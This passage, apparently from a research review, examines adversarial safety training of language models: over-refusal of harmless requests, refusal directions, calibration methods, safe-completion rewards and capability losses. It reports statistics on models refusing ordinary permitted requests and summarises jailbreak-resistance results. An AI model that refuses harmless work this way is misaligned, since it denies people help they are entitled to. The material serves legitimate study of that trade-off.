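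Lan and colleagues also looked for directions in the model's hidden states that control refusal. Removing three of them from the final R2D2 model cut the success rate of the fixed attacks from 25.0% to zero, but raised XSTest refusals from 22.8% to 96.8%. These directions therefore affected refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. In the model after 50 updates, removing three directions instead cut XSTest refusals from 100% to zero, but every answer to the 60 harmless prompts was empty or nonsensical, so the lower refusal rate didn't mean the model was useful.

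### Harmless cues in harmful prompts

Harmful training requests also contain harmless language. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, includes the phrase "can you help me" and asks for a video. If training always pairs such language with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse requests that contain only the harmless part. Röttger and colleagues had suspected something similar when Llama 2 refused questions about "killing" time. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea directly.

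The researchers asked GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 8B that had been modified not to refuse requests and fine-tuned it on refusals of the harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table shows how often the model refused each version.

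| Harmless version of a training request | Refused before training (%) | Refused after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6 | 71.4 |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2 | 70.6 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 45.4 |

Rewording the requests barely changed how often the model refused them, but removing details did, so the model seems to have linked refusal more to the requests' harmless content than to their exact wording. It still refused 45.4% of even the most distant versions.

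In a related test on Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused had hidden states closer to those of the cues than the ones it answered did. This fits the explanation, but the model was trained only on refusals, which would make it refuse far more than a normally trained model.

These experiments used ordinary safety fine-tuning, without searching for worst-case inputs. Training on attacks that hide the harmful part of a request could plausibly strengthen the link between harmless cues and refusal, because the model would have little besides those cues to base its refusal on.

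### How much the attack adds

The best evidence on these refusals comes from comparing adversarial training with refusal training that has no attack. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both on 130 OR-Bench prompts in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, and the table shows the percentage refused. ReFAT removes the refusal direction during training. LATPC, their own method, removes only that direction's most consistent coordinates and adds a correction when the model runs.

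| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0 | 22.5 | 13.1 | 28.5 |
| Refusal training, no attack | 18.6 | 49.2 | 23.1 | 30.2 |
| ReFAT | 29.2 | 45.7 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| LATPC | 26.2 | 45.0 | 33.1 | 29.7 |

On Llama 3, the attack seems to add to over-refusal. Two other forms of latent adversarial training led to even more refusals on that model, at rates of 37.2% and 44.6%. But on the other three models, ReFAT led to about as many refusals of harmless prompts as refusal training without an attack. Most of the over-refusal on Mistral and Gemma therefore appears to come from training on refusals rather than from the attack. The comparison is rough, because the methods may differ in their training data and a rate of 30% on 130 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 points.

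After adversarial training, the model's hidden states for harmless requests that look risky were closer to those for harmful requests and further from those for plainly harmless ones. One would expect this if the model had come to treat harmless cues as signs of harm, but Yi and colleagues did not test which cues were responsible.

### Calibration and better-matched harmless examples

LATPC's correction is meant to undo this movement. A simple classifier at each layer learns to distinguish risky-looking harmless requests from plainly harmless ones. When a new request's hidden state falls on the risky-looking side, the method moves it just far enough to cross to the other side.

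The correction cut refusals of harmless prompts from 83.1% to 45.0% on Mistral, from 52.3% to 36.2% on Llama 3 and from 48.5% to 33.1% on Gemma. All three rates remained well above those of the original models. On Mistral, the correction also raised the success rate of the strongest attack from 10.7% to 26.4%. The paper reports LATPC's over-refusal on Llama 3 as 26.2% in the main comparison but 36.2% in the test of the correction. If 36.2% is right, LATPC did worse than ReFAT on that model. Both the adversarial training and the classifiers used OR-Bench prompts, so these results don't show whether the correction works on harmless requests from another source.

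Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples in the training data with 248 harmless requests made from the harmful training prompts, then tested the model on prompts from other sources. Llama 3 refused 99.1% of database questions when trained with Alpaca and 5.4% when trained with the new requests. Refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, although the original model had refused only 16.8%. The change also raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 1.4% to 8.0%.

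The Alpaca baseline was unusually poor, refusing 95.8% of grade-school arithmetic problems. Still, the match between harmless and harmful training requests mattered. Dropping several details from the harmless examples raised the refusal rate on a set of general requests from 21.1% to 60.3%. This suggests that developers should choose utility data that covers the harmless content of their harmful prompts, instead of just adding more ordinary conversations.

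It may also be possible to reduce over-refusal without training. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, found that when a model wrongly refuses a request, words that would begin an answer are often still among its likely next words. Their method compares the model's predictions with and without an extreme safety instruction, then uses the difference to adjust which words the model picks. It cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average over five datasets, and refusals of malicious requests rose slightly.

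### Reasoning before refusing

A model that reasons before it answers can notice that a risky-looking request is harmless. AdvChain trains models on reasoning that goes wrong and then corrects itself, including 200 examples where the mistake is unnecessary caution. Zhu and colleagues compared AdvChain with other safety training methods on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

| Training | XSTest refusals (%) | Harmless WildJailbreak refusals (%) | Harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded (%) |
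|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.8 | 10.4 | 51.0 |
| AdvChain | 18.0 | 12.7 | 4.5 |
| STAR-1 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 8.0 |
| SafeChain | 28.8 | 14.7 | 38.0 |
| RealSafe | 66.4 | 60.6 | 2.0 |

AdvChain made the model much safer with only a small rise in over-refusal. Its harmless training prompts came from neither XSTest nor WildJailbreak, so the test used prompts from new sources. Increasing the share of training examples about unnecessary caution made the model refuse fewer harmless prompts but resist attacks less well. The researchers did not try replacing those 200 examples with ordinary helpful answers, so it is unclear how much the corrections themselves contributed.

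Reasoning doesn't help if the model's answer is effectively fixed before it starts. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that several open reasoning models rarely reasoned about how to carry out a harmful request, and that their final answers tended to be more harmful when they did. The researchers therefore trained a model, SEAR, to explore the harmful interpretation and then return to a safe answer.

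For harmful prompts, SEAR's training rewards harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and a safe final answer. For harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness. Each reward has to apply only to its own part of the response. When the researchers combined the two rewards into one score for the whole response, the reasoning became steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

The 1.5-billion-parameter SEAR model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, while the same starting model scored 0.892 when trained with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The harmless test prompts came from XSTest and two other collections that were not in the training data, although a tenth of the harmless training prompts were similarly risky-looking prompts from OR-Bench.

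The combined score is a poor measure of over-refusal. It is the quadratic mean of the two rates, √((a² + b²)/2), so a model that blocks every attack and refuses every harmless prompt would still score 0.71. A gain of 0.038 could come entirely from better resistance to attack. SEAR's reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when its answer is safe, so a developer would probably have to hide the reasoning from users.

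### Safe partial answers

A model doesn't have to choose between answering in full and refusing. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a method called safe-completion, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. Its reward for a response is

r = h × s

where h measures helpfulness and s measures safety, both between 0 and 1. To take invented figures, a complete but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing, and a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1. A safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so the model learns to give whatever help it safely can.

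The researchers trained one model with this safe-completion reward and an otherwise matched model to refuse, then tested both on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. On a scale from 1 to 4, safe-completion raised the helpfulness of safe answers by more than a point for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless ones. Its main effect was to replace bare refusals of malicious requests with warnings and safe alternatives. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and the two were similarly safe. The ChatGPT prompts are closer to ordinary use than those in XSTest, but Yuan and colleagues do not report separate results for kinds of harmless request missing from the training data.

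The matched models differ in what their training rewards, not in whether it includes attacks, so they can't be used to estimate how adversarial training affects over-refusal. OpenAI's comparison of two released models, GPT-5 and o3, is even less suitable because those models also differ in architecture and training data. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have the same limit. A finished model's harmless-refusal rate reflects all of its training, and isolating the effect of adversarial training would require a matched model trained without attacks.

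## Capability on tasks outside the safety training

Safety training can make a model worse at harmless tasks even when it still accepts them. Capability retention is how much of a model's skill on tasks outside the safety training remains afterward. Papers on reasoning models often measure the loss instead and call it the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the fall in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score did not fall. This definition does not distinguish lost reasoning ability from other causes of a lower score.

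### Three ways to lose points

Suppose a model's score on an arithmetic test falls from 80% to 60% after safety training. The model may be refusing some questions. It may have changed the format of its answers, for example by leaving out its working or writing the result in a place the scoring program doesn't read. Or it may no longer be able to do the arithmetic.

Standard tests can hide refusals. A chat model normally receives each message inside a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and ARC usually run without the template. ARC also scores the probability the model gives to each answer option, so the model has no chance to refuse.

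Xhonneux and colleagues asked each model 100 MMLU questions per subject with the chat template on. The original Zephyr 7B refused none of the 5,700 questions, the version trained with CAT refused 217, and the R2D2 model refused 308 (5.4%). R2D2's standard score of 61.7% was measured without the template, so it doesn't reflect these refusals. If the refused questions were as easy as the rest, refusing them would lower that score by about 3.3 points.

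Whether R2D2 refused a harmless request also depended on the wording. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". It answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests written in the commanding style of its harmful training prompts. A test with only one style of request could therefore make the model look either fine or useless.

A change in format can look like a catastrophic loss of knowledge. *MixAT* (2025) compares several safety-trained versions of Zephyr 7B. It scores them from 0 to 100 on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which another model grades the answers.

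| Training | ARC, easy part | ARC, hard part | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.0 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 61.4 |
| R2D2 | 80.1 | 52.9 | 56.1 | 50.2 |
| CAT | 78.2 | 51.1 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| Latent adversarial training, KL penalty | 50.3 | 34.5 | 55.4 | 62.1 |
| Latent adversarial training, ordinary fine-tuning | 31.7 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 54.4 |

With the KL penalty, latent adversarial training lowered the model's score by 31 points on easy school science questions but by less than one point on MMLU, and its conversation score rose slightly. It seems unlikely that a model would forget school science but keep its knowledge of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The version with ordinary fine-tuning scored no better than guessing on MMLU, yet its conversations were almost as good as the CAT model's. In both cases, the training probably changed how the model responds to the format of the test,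 but only rerunning the tests in other formats could confirm this.

One of Xhonneux and colleagues' CAPO models scored about zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. A model that had only forgotten the answers would still get about a quarter of them right by guessing, so this score is a further sign that something other than knowledge is missing.

An evaluator can separate the three causes as follows:

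1. Give the original and the trained model the same questions, with the chat template on.
2. Label each response as correct, wrong, a refusal, or impossible to score.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on the questions that both of them answered.
4. Repeat the test in several formats, such as choosing a letter, writing out the answer, and following a few worked examples.
5. Treat a loss as lost ability only if it remains in every format.

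Methods such as circuit breakers can turn an interrupted answer into nonsense. If this happens on a harmless question, a search for refusal phrases would miss it, so evaluators also need the "impossible to score" label.

### Scores before and after

The next table compares models before and after safety training. The knowledge column shows scores on MMLU for the first six rows and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, for the last three. The dialogue column shows MT-Bench scores out of 10. The maths column shows scores on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, and the code column shows scores on LiveCodeBench. The Llama 3 scores come from Yu and colleagues, CAPO from Xhonneux and colleagues, AdvChain from Zhu and colleagues, and consistency training from Han and colleagues.

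| Training and model | Harmless training data | Knowledge | Dialogue | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, no attack, Llama 3 8B | Chats | 65.9 → 65.0 | 7.24 → 6.85 | – | – |
| R2D2, Llama 3 8B | Chats | 65.9 → 64.4 | 7.24 → 6.66 | – | – |
| CAT, Llama 3 8B | Chats | 65.9 → 65.0 | 7.24 → 6.94 | – | – |
| Latent adversarial training, Llama 3 8B | Chats | 65.9 → 63.8 | 7.24 → 6.54 | – | – |
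| ReFAT, Llama 3 8B | Chats | 65.9 → 65.2 | 7.24 → 6.98 | – | – |
| CAPO, Phi-3-mini | None | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.14 → 7.53 | – | – |
| AdvChain, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 200 requests | – | – | 92.8 → 93.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 |
| Consistency, fixed answers, gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6 → 3.5 | – | 90.6 → 6.8 | – |
| Consistency, new answers, gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6 → 57.6 | – | 90.6 → 88.4 | – |
| Consistency, new answers, Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1 → 37.9 | – | 80.8 → 59.2 | – |

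Dialogue is the only task that closely resembles the utility data, and only in the rows marked "Chats". The knowledge, maths and code tests differ from the training data of every method. On Llama 3, dialogue scores still fell proportionally more than knowledge scores. CAT, for example, lowered the dialogue score by 4% and the MMLU score by just over 1%. This may be because the chats used as utility data are worse than what Llama 3 would have written itself. Multiple-choice questions also involve no writing, so they are a poor test of writing quality.

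The five adversarial methods in the table lower knowledge scores by only 0.7 to 2.2 points. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Xhonneux and colleagues tested maths or coding separately, so it is unclear whether skills that need long, exact answers were preserved as well as knowledge was.

Consistency training, which is related to but distinct from adversarial training, produced the largest losses in the table. Training gpt-oss-20b on answers generated in advance lowered its GPQA score to 3.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Refusals probably explain part of this drop, because Han and colleagues found that this version of the model refused many more harmless requests, but they did not count refusals on the maths and science questions.

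In a separate experiment on the same model, they traced a similar collapse to its training data. Some answers had run out of space before the model finished reasoning, and the software had stored them with no reasoning section. Training on these examples taught the model to skip its reasoning. Removing almost 2,000 of the 14,222 examples fixed the collapse, although the model still lost 15 to 35 points on the three capability tests.

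Han and colleagues' own method, which uses new answers, did much less damage to gpt-oss-20b than training on fixed answers. The comparison is not fair, however, because training on fixed answers involved about 112 updates, while training on new answers involved about 16, at a tenth of the learning rate. The milder training could account for much of the difference.

The damage was not always minimal, despite the title of Han and colleagues' paper. Qwen3-8B lost 21.6 points on MATH-500 with new answers, nearly as many as the 23.4 it lost with fixed ones. A limit on response length may have contributed. Han and colleagues usually limited this model's responses to 8,192 tokens, and even the original model scored only 80.8%, while the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 97.0% in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

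Another of their models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, became worse at formatting with little loss in maths when fixed answers were used. Its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 84.3% to 45.3%, while its MATH-500 score fell by only 1.6 points. With new answers, its IFEval score fell to 68.4%.

### AdvChain's maths and code scores

AdvChain, which trains models to correct flawed reasoning, appears to have reduced their capability very little. Besides the results in the table, DeepSeek-R1 7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, fell from 51.30% to 49.33%. Qwen3-4B's scores fell from 97.00% to 96.20% on MATH-500, from 71.35% to 69.50% on AIME and from 53.03% to 52.40% on LiveCodeBench.

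These changes are too small to interpret one at a time. DeepSeek's gain on MATH-500 is three problems out of 500, or 0.6 points, and the difference between two independent scores of about 93% on that many problems has a margin of error of about 3 points. Its loss on AIME is 0.6 of a problem, so the scores must be averages over several attempts. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between attempts, but 30 problems are still too few to estimate precisely how a model would do on others of the same kind. For a single model that solves about half of them, the margin of error can be as large as 18 points.

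Five of the six scores fell. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least five would fall about 11% of the time, so there may be a small real loss. Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models reason about as well as before, but their data can't rule out a loss of a few points on the hardest problems. They don't report how much scores vary across training runs. They also don't report maths or code scores for STAR-1 and SafeChain, the safety methods that don't use deliberate mistakes, so it is unclear whether practice in recovering from errors protected the models' reasoning or whether training on any reasoned answers would have had the same effect.

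### Large losses without an attacker

Other studies find a much larger loss of capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests. They trained one version on short refusals, each preceded by the same brief reasoning, and another on responses from SafeChain, which contain long reasoning. They did not train either version against an attacker or on harmless requests. All figures are percentages.

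| Stage of s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 60.4 |
| Then short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 0.8 |
| Or SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals made the model safe but left it worse at maths and science than before it had learned to reason. It solved 214 fewer problems on MATH-500, too many to be due to chance. After training on SafeChain, it gave three fewer correct answers on AIME, 14 fewer on GPQA and 21 fewer on MATH-500, but these losses are less certain. The SafeChain paper had reported that this training could improve some reasoning scores.

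The model trained on short refusals may have learned to stop reasoning early on maths problems as well as on harmful requests. If so, the training changed the format of its responses, and prompting it to continue reasoning might recover much of the loss. Huang and colleagues did not try such prompting or count refusals.

Their results for two other models suggest that the match between the safety data and the model matters. SafeChain's answers came from a DeepSeek model, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly after training on them. The LIMO model answered 16 fewer correctly, and its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that safety and reasoning seem to involve an unavoidable trade-off, but LIMO lost accuracy without becoming safer.

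AdvChain also trained on 1,000 examples for five passes, but it reduced capability far less than training on short refusals did. The amount of safety data therefore can't be the whole explanation. AdvChain's examples contain long and varied reasoning, and a fifth of them end in a helpful answer. The models also differ, so the comparison doesn't show which of these features matters.

Researchers disagree about how long the reasoning in safety data should be. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and reasoning ability, the opposite of Huang and colleagues' result. The harm in Huang and colleagues' experiment may have come from repeating the same text 1,000 times rather than from its brevity. The 2026 paper also describes a method that, during safety training, freezes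 the parameters most important for reasoning.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) states that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" reduces general performance. That claim is too strong, given how small AdvChain's changes are. The survey also reports that earlier training on human preferences, again without an attacker, reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the most effective remedy tested.

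### How much the attacker adds

Yu and colleagues' comparison of ReFAT with refusal training comes closest to isolating the effect of an attack during training. Both methods used the same refusals, but only ReFAT attacked the model as it trained, by removing the refusal direction. ReFAT scored higher on MT-Bench by 0.13 points on Llama 3, 0.24 on Mistral and 0.07 on Gemma. On MMLU, it scored 0.2 points higher on Llama 3 and the same on the other two. The attack therefore did not visibly lower scores on either benchmark, and most of the fall in MT-Bench scores came from the refusal training itself.

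CAT did slightly better than refusal training on MT-Bench for all three models, but worse on MMLU for Mistral (by 0.6 points) and Gemma (by 1.5 points). Yu and colleagues used a latent adversarial training model that other researchers had already released, so its lower scores may reflect different training data.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained with the preference loss that CAPO uses, both with and without an attack. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points.

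| Model | Attack in training | MMLU | ARC, easy part | ARC, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | No | −0.1 | +9.4 | +10.7 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | No | −4.1 | −2.1 | −5.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | Yes | −2.2 | +0.5 | −5.3 |

The attack lowered Gemma's scores and raised Phi-3-mini's. Gemma's gains without an attack are also suspect, because training a model to prefer refusals to harmful answers can't teach it school science. Gemma improved a lot on ARC but not on MMLU, which looks like another effect of the test's format. This makes the attack's apparent harm to its ARC score hard to interpret.

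Coalson and Hong compared more methods on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their control without an attacker trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun. The table gives averages over the five models, and general accuracy is also averaged over six multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

| Training | General accuracy (%) | MT-Bench | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
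| Original models | 63.4 | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Refusals, no attacker | 55.4 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| CAT | 62.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Latent adversarial training | 62.1 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| DeepRefusal | 62.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Coalson and Hong's method | 62.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

The models trained without an attacker, which served as the control, lost the most capability on average and gained the least resistance. This doesn't show that attacks protect capability, because the methods use different utility data and settings, and some of the models were ready-made. The control's results were also erratic. On Gemma 2 9B, it lowered general accuracy from 67.5% to 51.4% but left the MT-Bench score at 6.8 and barely improved resistance to attack. Since the model conversed as well as before, it probably didn't lose a quarter of its general ability, and the format of the tests is again a likely cause of the drop in accuracy.

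Coalson and Hong's own method kept conversation scores closest to the original model's. It uses a KL penalty and trains on answers that the original model wrote. When they replaced these answers with a fixed set written by other models, Gemma 2 2B's general accuracy stayed about the same, but it refused more harmless requests.

Together, these comparisons suggest that capability is lost mainly because of the refusal data and the way the model trains on them. The attacker's own effect is small in the best-matched comparison and changes direction in the others.

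### Other languages and later fine-tuning

The before-and-after comparisons consist mostly of short questions in English. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out code generation, long-context reasoning and conversation quality. Tasks that use tools would be a useful addition, because a single refusal or badly formatted command can stop a long job the model could otherwise finish.

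Users and companies also fine-tune models after the developer's safety training. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on harmless data in various languages. It compares how often each model complies with harmful requests and with ordinary ones, which helps distinguish a safer model from one that also fails to comply with ordinary requests.

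Gemma 3 1B complied with far more harmful requests, while its compliance with ordinary requests hardly changed. The smallest Qwen model complied with fewer harmful requests but also seemed to become less capable. After more than three passes through the data, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero across the models, apparently because they had stopped working properly. These were ordinary released models, so the results don't show whether adversarial safety training would survive later fine-tuning better or worse.

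### Designing a sound test

A sound test would train three copies of one model on the same refusals and utility data. One would train with the attack, one without it, and one with random perturbations of the same size. The random version matters because noise accounted for much of the benefit of perturbing embeddings in classifiers.

A control without an attack would need about 11 times as many updates to match CAT's computation, but it would then train much longer on refusals, which may itself reduce capability. The test should therefore include one control with the same number of updates as CAT and another with the same amount of computation.

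Researchers should also compare the copies at similar levels of resistance to attack. A control that has barely learned to refuse may keep its skills only because training changed it little. Training each version at several strengths would show how much capability it loses for a given gain in safety.

Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, and each test needs enough questions. Suppose two models both score about 60%, and an evaluator wants to measure the difference between them to within 2 percentage points. If each model answers its own random sample, each needs about 4,600 questions. If both answer the same questions, and exactly one model is right on 10% of them, about 960 questions are enough. AIME's 30 problems are far too few in either case.

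Researchers should choose the tasks, prompt formats and scoring rules before training, and keep those tasks out of any tuning. Yu and colleagues chose their training settings partly by testing on a small subset of MMLU, then reported MMLU as a measure of general capability. The subset was small and the effect is probably minor, but MMLU was no longer a clean test of skills the training never exercised. Researchers should also include at least some tasks that are unlike the utility data, for example reading a long document in Swahili or writing a program that has to run.
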